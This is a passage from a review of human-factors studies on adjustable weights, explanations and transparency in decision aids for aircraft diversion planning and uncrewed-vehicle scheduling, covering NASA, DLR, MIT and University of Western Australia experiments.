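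On a scale from 1 to 9, the operators rated the weights 8.33 for usefulness in choosing an airport and 7.83 for improving the planner's ability to handle unusual situations. They rated the factor table 7.67 for helpfulness. One participant said that "you would not find a dispatcher who would just be comfortable" deciding without knowing why. All six preferred the station with the new features, and they judged that it needed less work and kept them better informed.

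Operators were also more confident that they had chosen the right airports when they had the features (7.83 against 6.33 without; t(5) = 4.39, p = 0.01). This was the only one of the five ratings compared between the two versions of the station that differed significantly. Agreement that they would follow the station's recommendations without hesitation was similar with and without the features (5.67 against 5.17), and both averages were close to "neither agree nor disagree". They said they would be much more willing to rely on the planner for a hard task with little time, both with the features (8.00) and without them (7.33). One participant thought the tool still needed some "TLC" before anyone could trust it.

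Operators trusted their own choices more and the planner about the same. This may be a good result. One participant said the sliders showed how the computer's decision differed from their own, and a person who has tested a choice that way has some reason to be more confident in it. But some operators may also have moved the sliders until the planner's recommendation matched their own choice, and the ratings can't distinguish between these explanations.

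The researchers switched on the sliders, the factor table and the electronic checklist together, so the study also cannot separate their effects. The checklist got the highest liking score of the three, 8.67. Plays were available in both conditions, and selecting one always started the planner, so the study compared visible, adjustable weights with hidden, fixed ones. It did not test whether presets for each type of emergency are better than one set of weights for all emergencies, although using presets may have been the most important change to the planner's advice.

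Two papers also differ on how much explanation the plainer station offered. Brandt and colleagues say that both versions showed a window with the airport's weather, a rating of the route and statements of the planner's reasoning. *Measuring the Effectiveness of Human Autonomy Teaming* (Strybel, Keeler and colleagues, 2017), which analyses the operators' behaviour in the same sessions, lists the reasoning only for the version with the new features. If the second paper is right, the plainer station was a weaker baseline than it seems.

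### Longer decisions

Strybel and colleagues filmed the operators' eyes with a camera on each display and timed the diversions that had a clear start and end, about three per operator in each scenario. Operators took an average of 101 seconds to change a flight plan with the new features and 64 seconds without them (p = 0.026). The table breaks down those times by where the operators were looking.

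| Seconds per flight-plan change | With the features | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | 53.6 | 27.5 |
| Traffic map | 38.0 | 20.7 |
| Other displays | 9.6 | 15.5 |
| Total | 101.2 | 63.7 |

Time on the planner nearly doubled, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.009). Adjusting the sliders does not explain all of the increase. When operators left the sliders alone, they still looked at the planner for 41.9 seconds, 14 seconds longer than without the features, although this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). The operators seem to have been reading the table, as its designers hoped.

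The extra 37 seconds or so matter little for one flight. An airliner cruising at 450 knots covers fewer than five nautical miles in that time, which will rarely put an airport out of reach. Over six diversions, the extra time adds up to nearly four minutes of a 50-minute scenario, and it would matter more to an operator handling two emergencies at once.

The drop in the share of time spent on the other displays, from 21% to 9% (p = 0.06), is harder to judge. These displays held the flight instruments, the airport charts and a map of the country, and Strybel and colleagues had planned to treat looks at them as a sign that the operator was checking the planner's advice. Operators may have found everything they needed in one place, and half of them told Brandt and colleagues that they skipped the charts because they already knew the airports. But the factor table contains the planner's own data,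 so if the planner has an old weather report, the table will repeat it, and operators can catch the mistake only by looking elsewhere.

Operators rated their workload at intervals during each scenario, and they rated it lower with the new features. Battiste and colleagues later cited the eye-gaze data as further evidence of lower workload, which is odd because the data show people looking longer and deciding more slowly. More likely, the work took longer but felt easier, perhaps because operators no longer had to remember as many facts.

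### Who moved the sliders

The high ratings for the weights give no hint of how seldom operators changed them.

| Event | Operators (of 6) who moved a slider | Weight changed |
|---|---|---|
| Fire in a lavatory | 5 | Distance |
| Bad weather at the destination | 2 | Distance, flying time |
| Fire in a wheel well | 1 | Flying time |
| Medical emergency | 1 | Distance, flying time |

Strybel and colleagues report no adjustments for the milder faults, such as a broken weather radar or an overheating windshield. In the medical emergency, which the designers had used to demonstrate the sliders, five of the six operators kept the preset weights.

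The lavatory fire is the exception. A fire on board is a reason to land at the nearest suitable runway, and five experienced people, working on separate days, all decided that the planner's weight on distance was wrong for this event. When nearly everyone makes the same correction, the developers should change the preset so that the next operator doesn't have to make it during a fire. A log of slider movements would be worth keeping just to find such corrections.

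Operators adjusted only the weights for distance and flying time, leaving fuel, services, medical care and risk unchanged. They may have been content with the other weights, or they may have best understood distance and time, which matter in every emergency and have obvious units. The presets also caused some confusion, and Brandt and colleagues list among the things they "didn't get quite right" that participants did not always understand the goal of a play. An operator who is unsure what a play is meant to achieve would struggle to judge whether its weights are right.

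### The same tool in the cockpit

NASA and its partners then put the planner, the plays and the sliders on a tablet and mounted it beside the captain's seat of a Boeing 737 simulator at the University of Iowa. Twelve airline pilots, seven of them with more than 10,000 flying hours, each flew six short scenarios, three with the new features and three without. Each set of three included one emergency at each of three levels of severity. Colleagues in Long Beach, California, played the dispatcher and the air traffic controller.

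With the features, the tablet showed four recommended airports, the factor table, the sliders and an electronic checklist. Without them, it showed the four airports but not the reasons for recommending them, and the pilot looked up the procedures in a paper handbook.

In *Analysis of Airline Pilots Subjective Feedback to Human Autonomy Teaming*, Cover, Reichlen and colleagues (2018) found that the pilots clearly preferred the full version on four of five questions. On the fifth, situation awareness, the preference was too weak to be reliable. The features made no significant difference to the pilots' ratings of workload or situation awareness after each flight, and Battiste and colleagues report the same for trust. If anything, workload was slightly higher with the features among both more and less experienced pilots, whereas the ground operators had found their work lighter.

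The features also did not change how long pilots took to deal with an emergency. With the features, the share of time pilots spent looking at the tablet rose from 34% to 47%, and the share they spent with paper documents fell from 18% to 10%. They may have saved about as much time by not leafing through a handbook as they spent reading the factor table. This is only a guess, because the ground operators also had paper checklists in one condition and still took longer with the new features. Pilots who spent a larger share of their time on the full version of the tablet also reported less workload. The tool may have made the work lighter, or pilots with less to do may have had more time for the tablet.

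Five of the 12 pilots never moved a slider, and two moved one in only a single scenario. Three pilots adjusted the weights in a mild emergency, six in a moderate one and four in a severe one, for a total of 13 of 36 flights. These figures do not quite agree, because the counts by severity imply that four pilots used the sliders just once. Either way, the pilots left the weights alone on most flights.

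The pilots also accepted the recommendations less often as the emergencies got worse. In mild cases most took the top-ranked airport. In severe cases only four of the 12 did so with the features, against six without them, and four rejected every airport on the list, against three without. Differences of one or two pilots are well within chance. The low acceptance in both conditions is more informative, and it may reflect what the planner was made for. Brandt and colleagues list its uses as weather diversions, medical emergencies and less critical system failures, whereas the original Emergency Landing Planner was for serious emergencies. Some of the rejected recommendations may also have been bad, and the published results do not show which rejections were justified. It is also unclear from the results whether "top-ranked" refers to the original list or to one that a pilot had already reordered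 with the sliders.

### Why pilots left the weights alone

The simplest explanation is that operators agreed with the weights developers had preset for each play, and so had no reason to change them. This fits the medical emergency at the ground station and the mild cases in the cockpit, where most pilots took the first airport on the list. It doesn't fit the severe cockpit cases. Two-thirds of the pilots there turned down the planner's first choice, which suggests that the ranking did not match their priorities, yet only a third of them tried to change it.

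Time pressure might explain that. A pilot with a fire in the wheel well has little time to adjust sliders, and the counts of three, six and four would fit if mild emergencies gave pilots nothing to correct and severe ones gave them no time. But the counts are very small, and the lavatory fire is evidence against this explanation, since it was urgent and five of six ground operators still moved a slider. They had a single obvious correction to make and, unlike the pilots, did not have to fly an aircraft at the same time.

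The pilots also had little training. The researchers described the pilots' training on the tools as minimal, while ground operators had three and a half hours with the station. Learning how a slider affects a ranking takes some practice, especially when its ends are labeled only "min" and "max" and the scales behind the factors aren't shown, and an emergency is a bad time to get that practice.

Pilots may also not have needed the sliders. They could get a different airport by choosing the second or third on the list, or by ignoring the list. Changing the weights takes longer, and is worth doing only if the list lacks a good option or the operator wants to know what they would give up by favoring one priority. Pilots often come to the tablet with an airport in mind. Many told Cover and colleagues that the tool was useful for confirming what they already planned to do, which required only the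 table.

If that is what happened, the sliders may have helped even operators who never moved them. An operator could see from the sliders that time and medical care were set high, and decide that the planner had suited its priorities to the emergency. One operator praised the display because it "gave me the ability to see why", and mentioned control over the weights second. A plain bar chart of the weights might have provided much of the benefit, but nobody tested one against the sliders.

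The low use also makes it less clear that the sliders let pilots and software negotiate. Pilots may have left the presets alone because they were good, but the researchers who analysed the cockpit data acknowledged that sliders might be an ineffective way to negotiate. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by giving some pilots a deliberately poor preset. If they correct it with the sliders, they left the other presets alone because those were good. If they override the planner by hand or, worse, follow it, the sliders have failed as a way to negotiate.

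### Did the decisions improve?

Nobody measured whether operators chose better airports when they could change the weights. Strybel and colleagues end their summary of the ground study by asking, "Did additional time result in better resolutions?" The cockpit study recorded which recommendations pilots accepted, how long they took and how they felt, but it didn't answer that question either.

Although a diversion has no single right answer, researchers could still have compared choices by how long the sick passenger took to reach a suitable hospital, how much fuel was left on landing, or whether the weather at the chosen airport stayed within limits. They could have asked a panel of dispatchers who had not seen the planner's ranking to judge each choice. They could also have planted an error in the factor table and counted how many people noticed.

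Strybel and colleagues list what a proper evaluation would need, including operators with different levels of skill, use over a long period, and enough participants to detect a change in performance. The ground study had six people for a day each. With so few people, even a large improvement in decisions might not have shown up.

The planner also ranked only alternate airports, so no change to the weights could make it suggest continuing to the destination or waiting for the weather to clear. Brandt and colleagues noted after the study that airlines hate diversions and that the tool should help avoid them.

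### After the sliders

NASA's next step was to ask operators for their preferences earlier. Ho, Johnson and colleagues (2017), in *Application of Human-Autonomy Teaming to an Advanced Ground Station*, describe software that, once an operator starts a play, works out which tasks need doing and can carry some of them out itself, including sending new routes to aircraft. The question is then when it may do so. NASA's *Contingency Management with Human Autonomy Teaming* (2018), a set of workshop slides, answers with thresholds that users set in advance for each dimension, such as risk, delay and fuel. Depending on how a solution measures up, the software does one of four things:

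- carries it out and tells the operator
- announces it and goes ahead unless the operator objects
- offers several options to choose from
- leaves the task to the operator

A dispatcher might let the software reroute a flight on its own when the delay is under ten minutes and the risk is very low. Operators can set such thresholds when they aren't busy, which is less stressful than moving sliders. Unlike a weight, a limit on risk also holds however short the delay is. But an operator who set the limits months ago may not remember them when the software acts on them, and so may again not know what the tool is prioritizing.

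Later NASA work kept the plays and dropped the sliders. Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems for Wildland Firefighting*, had ten certified drone pilots each supervise four small drones above a simulated wildfire. In half of the trials, an assistant tracked the risk to the mission and recommended plays, such as sending a drone back to base, and the pilot could type "why" to get the reasons. When one drone's battery was draining too fast, all ten pilots acted when they had the assistant, but only two did without it. As in the cockpit study, ratings of workload, situation awareness and trust did not differ significantly with and without the assistant. Several pilots wanted the reasons displayed without having to ask.

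The drone pilots needed the assistant mainly to notice the problem, which a slider for adjusting weights could not have done for them. Nine of the ten followed its recommendations in both scenarios, and the tenth acted before one arrived. The recommendations were scripted to suit the event, so following them was always sensible. Like NASA's 2016 experiment on explanations, the study therefore could not show whether people would accept bad advice.

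Suzuki and Dao, in *A Flight Replanning Tool for Terminal Area Urban Air Mobility Operations*, applied the idea of a factor table to air taxis. Their 2022 tool offers alternative routes when a landing site closes, and a planned second version would compare them on distance, risk to people on the ground, terrain and weather. Among the limitations, they list that the version they tested did not yet show these factors and that they had not evaluated the quality of the decisions.

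The tools most similar to NASA's sliders now come from Germany. In *DLR Project NICo*, González Cabeza, Petersen and colleagues (2025) at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) tested a tablet app with seven two-pilot crews in an Airbus A320 simulator. In the simulated flight, the flaps jammed shortly after take-off, so the aircraft burned more fuel and needed a longer runway. The app ranked airports on distance, fuel on arrival, spare runway length and crosswind. It compared each airport with an imaginary one that had the best value on every factor and another that had the worst. The four factors started with equal weights, which pilots could change.

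The crews were flying an aircraft that needed more runway than usual, which is a reason to give spare runway length more than an equal weight. The study was meant to find out whether equal weights matched the pilots' reasoning. The published results include a low average workload (7.4 on a scale from 0 to 100) and favourable comments, but they do not report whether anyone changed a weight or whether the equal weights proved right.

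In *Evaluation of an Alternate Airport Assistant Prototype* (2025), Paul, González Cabeza and Schmitz showed 14 pilots a related prototype, based on filters, by video call. Pilots could set limits on crosswind, distance, fuel and spare runway, and a chart showed how many runways would meet each limit. Like NASA's thresholds, filters don't require pilots to judge how one factor trades off against another. Pilots can also see immediately when they are asking for too much, because the runways disappear. The ranking still weighted all factors equally, with forecast thunderstorm clouds added as a fifth.

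*Development of the Explainable Intelligent Alternate Airport Assistant (EIAAA)* (Niermann, Küls and colleagues, 2025) describes a DLR tool that comes closest to NASA's plays. It has four modes (situational awareness, medical, technical and land as soon as possible), and each loads its own weights. The medical mode favours a short flight, good weather, available care and a quick drive to the hospital. The table lists the factors with the most weight first, so pilots can see the priorities from the order of the rows and change them if they look wrong. Pilots can also put any airport in the last of the table's three columns to see why it ranks below the others, whereas NASA's pilots in 2016 had to look up alternatives one at a time.

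The assistant also addresses the lack of practice. Its situational awareness mode runs throughout an ordinary flight and always shows the three airports it would choose if something went wrong now, so crews can compare these with their own picks. DLR is also testing a feature that lets crews simulate a failure and watch the ranking change. Niermann and colleagues report that the assistant reduces pilots' mental load, but they give no figures. Hawkeye, a successor project that DLR began in 2025, is preparing the tool for the market. Its version weighs as many as 15 factors per airport. Fifteen sliders would be too many to adjust in an emergency, so pilots will depend even more on whoever sets the presets. Everyday use could also produce a long record, which NASA's studies lacked, of where pilots and the planner disagree and which of them turned out to be right.

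## Changing the goals of an uncrewed-vehicle scheduler during a mission

Pilots diverting one aircraft at a time mostly did not adjust NASA's weight sliders. An operator supervising several uncrewed vehicles has more reason to adjust a planner, because it keeps producing new schedules and the mission's priorities can change between them. A group at MIT built a planning aid for this job and let some operators change its objective function during a mission. *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm* (Clare, Cummings and colleagues, 2012) reports an experiment with 30 people. Clare's master's thesis, *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (2010), gives more of the figures from the same experiment.

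### Four vehicles that bid for tasks

In the simulation, one operator supervised a fixed-wing drone, a rotary-wing drone, an uncrewed boat and an armed drone. The vehicles searched an area of land and sea for ten hidden, moving targets, tracked the ones they found and destroyed the hostile ones. The operator classified each target as hostile, friendly or unknown, and had to approve every weapon launch.

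The operator created tasks, such as searching a patch of the map, but could not direct individual vehicles. The vehicles' onboard computers divided the tasks up by auction. Each computer works out how much a task would add to the score of its vehicle's existing plan and bids that amount. If the boat's plan is worth 10 points and adding a target near the shore would raise it to 13, the boat bids 3. The rotary-wing drone would have to turn back to reach the target and would gain only 1 point, so the boat gets the task. The vehicles exchange bids and choose again until no two of them hold the same task.

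The auction is quick because the vehicles exchange bids rather than full descriptions of their situations. Cummings, How and colleagues, in *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, report that it could plan ten tasks for four vehicles in under a second. The vehicles can also carry on if they lose contact with the ground.

A planner at the ground station predicted how the vehicles would bid and used the objective function to score the resulting schedule. When a new schedule scored at least 5% better than the current one, a button turned green and flashed. The operator could then compare the two schedules, drag in a task the planner had left out to see if it would fit, and accept the new schedule or keep the old one.

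The original formula rewarded schedules that covered as many tasks as possible and kept delays between tasks short. High-priority tasks counted for more. About 35% of participants in an earlier experiment found this planner frustrating. One wrote that the automation "doesn't have same priorities I do".

### Switches instead of sliders

The MIT group replaced the fixed formula with one built on five goals that an operator could turn on or off.

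- Area coverage: the vehicles explored unsearched ground, and stopped following targets they had already found or carrying out the operator's own search tasks.
- Search and loiter tasks: the vehicles went to the places the operator had marked.
- Target tracking: the vehicles followed as many known targets as possible.
- Hostile destruction: the armed drone received tasks to attack hostile targets.
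- Fuel efficiency: the vehicles travelled more slowly and refuelled less often.

Turning a goal on gave it a weight of 1.0, and turning it off gave it a weight of 0.05. The designers chose these weights in pilot tests, aiming to make the vehicles behave as people expected. Because the lower weight was not zero, a goal that was off could still influence the schedule when the selected goals left a vehicle with nothing to do. This would have been dangerous for the goal of attacking hostile targets, since the scheduler could have assigned a strike to an armed drone that had no other work. The designers therefore gave that goal a weight of 0 when it was off.

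The designers chose switches over sliders because of anchoring, a bias that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974. People who estimate a number from a given starting value tend to stay too close to it. An operator who finds a slider at 0.5 and wants tracking to count for far more might stop at 0.7 when 0.9 would be closer to their intent. A switch has no intermediate values where the operator could stop too early.

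A switch also can't rank goals, which operators in this experiment needed to do. At one point they were told to prioritize tracking targets closely, then saving fuel, then destroying hostile targets. They could turn on all three goals, but the planner would then treat them as equally important. Clare and colleagues suggested trying high, medium and low settings, or a ranked list. They didn't compare switches with sliders, so the experiment can't show whether anchoring would have been a problem.

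Equal weights also may not have had equal effects. Three of the 20 participants who could change the goals noted that the planner seemed to favour some goals, although the instructions described every selected goal as equal. Clare suspected a weakness in the planner. The scales could also be responsible if some goals' scores varied much more from schedule to schedule than others, as in the example of the family choosing among equally safe cars.

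### Three versions, two missions

The 30 participants were mostly students, with an average age of 21, and one had military experience. Nobody yet did this job for a living, so Clare considered a general group suitable for a first test. Each person trained for about 45 minutes and then used one of three versions of the planner, with ten people on each. The fixed-goals group had the original formula and could not change it. The one-goal group could select one of the five goals at a time, and the free-choice group could select any combination.

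Everyone ran two 20-minute missions. In the steady mission, the orders throughout were to track all targets found and destroy the hostile ones. In the changing mission, new orders arrived every five minutes.

| Minute | Orders in the changing mission |
|---|---|
| 0 | Cover as much area as possible to find new targets. Tracking is a low priority. Destroy nothing. |
| 5 | Search the south-east and south-west. Second, track known targets. Destroy nothing. |
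| 10 | Track all targets closely. Second, save fuel. Third, destroy hostile targets. |
| 15 | Destroy all hostile targets. |

The next table gives the average results, with the steady mission first in each cell and the changing mission second.

| | Fixed goals | One goal | Free choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area covered | 61% / 60% | 62% / 61% | 64% / 63% |
| Targets found | 72% / 90% | 87% / 91% | 84% / 89% |
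| Time that found targets were tracked | 90% / 88% | 85% / 85% | 91% / 89% |
| Hostile targets destroyed, out of 5 | 2.7 / – | 3.5 / 3.2 | 3.4 / 3.9 |

None of the differences between the groups was statistically significant. The largest were in the steady mission, where the fixed-goals group found 12 to 15 percentage points fewer targets than the other groups and destroyed 2.7 hostile targets, compared with about 3.5 in the other groups. With ten people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed real differences of that size.

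If these gaps are real, they appeared in the mission where being able to change goals should have mattered least. The orders may explain the gaps. The steady mission's orders did not mention looking for more targets, but operators with an "area coverage" switch in front of them had a reminder that they could search. Finding more targets would also have given them more hostile ones to destroy. The changing mission opened with an order to search, and all three groups found about 90% of the targets. Clare suggested that people may have done better in the changing mission because its orders reminded them of the goals more often, because the orders were more specific, or because the scenario was easier.

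The table has no figure for hostile targets destroyed by the fixed-goals group in the changing mission. Clare left it out of the comparison because of a design flaw. These operators could not stop the planner from proposing strikes while the orders forbade them. They could refuse a strike request only by pressing a button that also relabelled the target as unknown. All ten operators used it, and many never changed the label back, so those targets survived after the orders changed.

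### More aware and more confident

The researchers measured situation awareness by asking participants questions about the mission in a chat window, and by checking whether they correctly relabelled unknown targets after intelligence reports identified them as friendly or hostile.

| | Fixed goals | One goal | Free choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat questions answered correctly | 80% / 70% | 75% / 85% | 95% / 95% |
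| Unknown targets relabelled correctly | 40% / 47% | 63% / 77% | 65% / 90% |
| Own performance, rated 1 to 5 | 2.8 / 3.0 | 3.1 / 3.2 | 3.9 / 3.7 |
| Confidence, rated 1 to 5 | 2.6 / 2.6 | 2.9 / 2.8 | 3.7 / 3.2 |

The free-choice group did best on all four measures in both missions. Clare and colleagues think that choosing the goals kept these operators more involved in the mission, and so more aware of it. That is plausible, but the evidence on awareness is limited because the changing mission had only two chat questions. In a group of ten people, a score of 95% is 19 correct answers out of 20, and 70% is 14.

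Clare's thesis also includes a warning that Clare and colleagues left out of the 2012 article. The analysis used about 36 statistical tests, so about two would look significant by chance at the usual threshold of 0.05. At a stricter threshold of 0.0014, which allows for this, the differences in situation awareness are no longer significant. The free-choice group's ratings of its own performance and confidence are still significantly higher than the fixed-goals group's.

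The design flaw may have exaggerated some other differences between the groups. Almost four minutes into the changing mission, participants had to answer a question in the chat window. The fixed-goals group took 22 seconds on average, and the other two groups took 9. Clare and colleagues took this as a sign that operators who could change the goals had attention to spare. But the orders still forbade strikes at that point, and only the fixed-goals group had to keep dismissing requests to approve them. Near the end of the mission, when strikes were allowed, the free-choice group was still the fastest, at 6 seconds, compared with 10 for the one-goal group and 12 for the fixed-goals group. The share of time that operators were busy did not differ significantly between the groups.

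The ratings are hard to interpret because the free-choice group rated its own performance almost a point higher than the fixed-goals group did, but its results were not significantly better. Either the free-choice group was overconfident or the fixed-goals group did not realise how well it was doing. All three groups were about equally satisfied with the planner's schedules. Similarly, NASA's ground operators trusted their own choices more when they had sliders, but trusted the planner about the same.

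### One goal at a time

The first order of the changing mission was to find targets. After five minutes, the one-goal group had found an average of 7.0 of the ten targets, compared with 5.8 for the fixed-goals group and 5.9 for the free-choice group (p = 0.02). With a single goal selected, the planner planned almost entirely for that goal, which suited an order with one clear priority.

Other orders had two or three priorities, and these operators could follow them only by switching between goals. They changed goals an average of 28.3 times per mission, or about once every 42 seconds, compared with 12.4 times for the free-choice group. Four of the ten complained in writing about the limit of one goal.

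Three operators destroyed a hostile target when their orders forbade it, and all three were in the one-goal group. The planner scheduled strikes only when the operator had selected destroying targets as a goal, and the operator then had to approve the launch, so each breach required two wrong choices. Clare could not tell whether inexperience, poor training, the design or constantly switching goals caused the breaches. If the breaches had been spread at random among the 30 participants, all three would have been in the same group about 9% of the time, so their grouping could also be due to chance.

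In the fixed-goals group, by contrast, the planner kept proposing forbidden strikes, and all ten operators refused every one. Operators who have just selected "destroy hostile targets" may expect a strike request and approve it without checking their orders, while operators who never asked for a strike have a reason to check. If so, adjustable goals can weaken the approval step meant to catch mistakes. The experiment did not test this, and the free-choice group, which could also select strikes, had no breaches.

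Clare also looked for habits associated with good performance among the 20 operators who could change goals. Those who made more changes in total covered more ground, but those who made more changes each time they opened the schedule screen covered less. Both patterns would appear if the best operators opened the screen often and made few changes each time. The analysis was exploratory and the group was small, so this is more a hypothesis than a result.

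### "Trick it into doing things"

Participants in all three groups complained about the planner. One in the free-choice group, which had the most control available, wrote, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things", and felt that much of the decision-making was hidden. A participant in the one-goal group did not understand why tasks went unassigned while some vehicles were apparently idle.

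Clare and colleagues argue that adjustable goals make a planner more transparent. The goals do show the operator what the planner is trying to achieve, but these complaints were about vehicles that appeared idle when the screen gave no reason. Such a vehicle might have been about to refuel, or too slow to reach the task in time, and turning goals on and off would not reveal the reason. In the thesis, Clare recommended telling operators why the planner could not assign a task, which might have addressed the complaints more directly than changing the weights.

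The complaint also reflects how indirect the controls were. Just over half of all participants wanted to assign particular vehicles to particular tasks. An operator who wanted the boat to go to a certain bay could only create a search task there, turn on the goal for search tasks and hope the boat won the auction. NASA's sliders had the same limit, because a weight applies to every option at once. Letting operators choose the vehicle would have solved this, but it would also have returned to them some of the work the planner was meant to do.

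### What the operators added

Clare and colleagues leave open whether the operators simply set the weights better than the designers had, or helped the system do something that no automatic setting could have done. The experiment did not cleanly test either explanation, because the fixed-goals group had a different formula rather than the new one with its weights locked, and no fixed formula could have followed orders that changed every five minutes.

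It would be useful to compare the free-choice group with a version of the new planner that turned goals on and off automatically when new orders arrived. If the automatic version did as well, the operators had only been passing on the orders. If the operators did better, it would be worth finding out what they had noticed. Clare suggested using many simulated missions to search for the best settings, but thought this would be difficult because the best outcome of such a mission is hard to define.

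Cummings and colleagues found a clearer human contribution with the same test bed. People guiding the planner improved performance by up to 50%, though not on tasks that needed fast and precise calculation. To keep up with events, each vehicle planned its search only four waypoints ahead, so it could miss a promising area further away. The operator could see the whole map and create a search task there. Participants in all three groups of the 2012 experiment could do this, so they had access to the biggest gain from human judgement even if they couldn't change the goals. That may be one reason that the ability to change goals made so little difference to the results.

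In another experiment that Clare describes, people matched Tomahawk missiles to missions and targets. They could choose and rank the criteria that a search algorithm used, then correct its answer by hand. Their plans were about as good as those they made with a more manual tool, but took far fewer steps. For a planning tool that people use all day, saving that much effort could be worthwhile even if the plans are no better.

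The MIT system's auction method also worked outdoors. *Flight testing a heterogeneous multi-UAV system with human supervision* (2012) describes one operator supervising three quadrotors and a fixed-wing aircraft in support of a cargo drone's resupply mission. Thirteen of 14 trials succeeded. The operator added and changed tasks, so the trials support the auction method but provide little evidence about adjustable goals. The planner also churned, repeatedly changing its assignments and routes because of the uncertainty of working outdoors. Frequent changes to the goals would be another source of churn.

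*Mixed-initiative strategies for real-time scheduling of multiple unmanned vehicles* (Clare, Macbeth and Cummings, 2012) covers operators' changes to the objective function, as well as flight tests that examine the effects of uncertainty and vehicle failures. A later experiment with 40 participants by Ramchurn, Fischer and colleagues (2015) compared ways of assigning tasks. People who shared the job with an algorithm had a lower workload and replanned better than people who did it all by hand. This supports having a planner, but the comparison was with manual work, not with a planner whose weights the operator could not change.

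### When the operator and the score disagree

The results of a 2007 experiment by Forest and colleagues appeared to count against adjustable weights. As Clare describes it, six people planned a mission for several drones before take-off. They knew each target's location and value, and how risky it would be to attack. Some versions of the interface had sliders for five factors: target value, risk, the share of missiles used, distance and mission time. The instructions encouraged participants to get as much target value as possible in as little time as possible.

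The best plans, judged on value and time, came from an interface without adjustable weights, but participants gave their highest ratings to the interface that offered the most control. They found the sliders intuitive and trusted the plans more. In discussions afterwards, they confirmed that they had set their own limits on risk and considered other factors besides value and time.

The operators were wrong by the terms of the task, since they pursued goals other than the two they were given. The sliders may have encouraged this, because a slider marked "risk" suggests that the operator should consider risk.

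The result was also nearly inevitable. If a planner finds the best plan for a formula, and the researchers score plans with the same formula, changing the weights cannot raise the score. An operator could improve the score only where the algorithm had missed the best plan. A test like this can measure how far operators depart from the designers' priorities, but not whether they were right to do so.

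The scoring rule seems a worse guide to a real mission than the operators' judgment. It gave no credit for avoiding danger, so a plan that lost two aircraft to save five minutes could outscore one that brought every aircraft back. The participants could see the risk of each target and had good reason to consider it. Still, six people's private limits on risk are not a sound basis for a mission either, and a commander may have reasons to accept danger that the person moving the sliders does not know about.

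Researchers could separate sensible departures from mistakes by scoring each plan on every factor. Here are three invented plans.

| Plan | Target value | Mission time | Chance of losing an aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90 | 60 minutes | 30% |
| Y | 85 | 65 minutes | 10% |
| Z | 85 | 65 minutes | 35% |

A score based on value and time ranks X first and gives Y and Z the same score. An operator who chooses Y gives up a little value and time for much less risk, and could defend that choice to a commander. Choosing Z is a mistake because X is better in every column, so no set of weights would justify it. The scoring rule was at fault if most of the lower-scoring plans were like Y, but the operators were using the sliders badly if many were like Z.

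The 2012 experiment avoided much of this problem. Its five goals closely matched the results that the researchers measured, and participants knew how the researchers would judge them. The orders also set a standard that did not depend on anyone's weights. The three operators who destroyed a target too early were wrong however much they valued destroying targets. In the older study, a low-scoring plan might still have been good.

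The higher trust in the 2007 study needs the same caution, since people may trust a plan more because they helped to shape it, whether or not it is better. Thomer (2007), one of Forest's co-authors, wrote a thesis on designing such algorithms so that people trust them to the right degree, and found that the design affected trust, the algorithm's performance and, in some cases, the quality of the plans. But operators still needed more information about the algorithm, its solution and how it had reached that solution before they could judge how far to trust the algorithm.

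## Explaining advice that is sometimes wrong in uncrewed-vehicle missions

To test whether information about an algorithm helps operators judge it, researchers need an aid that is sometimes wrong, and they need to know when it is wrong. NASA's 2016 experiment on explanations met neither condition, because its planner always recommended the best option it had found. A group at the University of Western Australia, with advice from the Australian defence organisation, designed a task in which the aid makes deliberate errors. The aid recommends one of two uncrewed vehicles for a mission, and the participant accepts the recommendation or sends the other vehicle. The researchers decide beforehand which recommendations will be wrong, so they can count misuse and disuse separately.

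### Choosing between two vehicles

A map shows two vehicles, which may travel by air, land or water, and the path each would take to a search area. Each vehicle is scored on arrival time, how easily others could detect it, and fuel use, with lower scores being better. Each mission assigns weights to these factors, such as 45%, 45% and 10%, which the participant can see but not change. Symbols on the map mark conditions such as rain. A condition on a vehicle's path changes one of that vehicle's scores, and the participant can ignore conditions elsewhere.

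In effect, the vehicle that does better on a factor gets that factor's whole weight, and the right choice is the vehicle with more than half of the total weight. Unlike in a weighted sum, arriving one minute earlier counts as much as arriving 20 minutes earlier. In this invented mission, rain on vehicle 1's path adds eight minutes to its journey.

| | Weight | Vehicle 1 | Vehicle 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
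| Minutes to arrive | 45% | 20, or 28 with the rain | 24 |
| Ease of detection | 45% | 6 | 4 |
| Fuel | 10% | 30 | 35 |

An aid that leaves out the rain recommends vehicle 1, which then scores better on time and fuel, together worth 55% of the weight. With the rain included, vehicle 2 scores better on time and detection, which together are worth 90%.

Because the weights are fixed, every mission has a right answer, unlike the choice between two airports. The drawback is that participants can catch the aid's miscalculations but can't object to its priorities, which is the kind of disagreement adjustable weights are meant for.

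### A fuller display, and little change in misuse

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, gave this task to 131 undergraduates. Each completed 200 missions, with up to 25 seconds per mission. The aid was wrong on 25% of missions, either because it missed a relevant condition or because it miscalculated the effect of one. The researchers warned participants that the aid was "only reasonably reliable", and after every mission the screen showed whether the aid and the participant had been right.

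Each participant completed 100 missions with a plain display and 100 with a fuller one. The plain display had a table with taller rows for factors that carried more weight. The fuller display also marked which vehicle the aid rated better on each factor, and its bar graphs showed how the aid had calculated each score, with a symbol for every condition counted and the amount it added or subtracted. The plain display roughly matches level 1 of the US Army's transparency scheme, and the fuller one covers all three levels.

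| | Plain display | Fuller display |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Time per correct decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Workload, rated 1 to 10 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Trust, rated 1 to 5 | 2.4 | 2.6 |

Every difference in the table is statistically significant except the one in rejections. Sensitivity rose from 1.81 to 2.15, so participants got better at telling good recommendations from bad. Their bias towards accepting also grew, from −0.25 to −0.39.

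In 100 missions, the aid gave correct advice 75 times and wrong advice 25 times. Participants made the right choice in about 82 or 83 missions with the plain display and 86 or 87 with the fuller one. Nearly all of that gain came from accepting correct advice more often. With either display, they accepted about seven of the 25 wrong recommendations.

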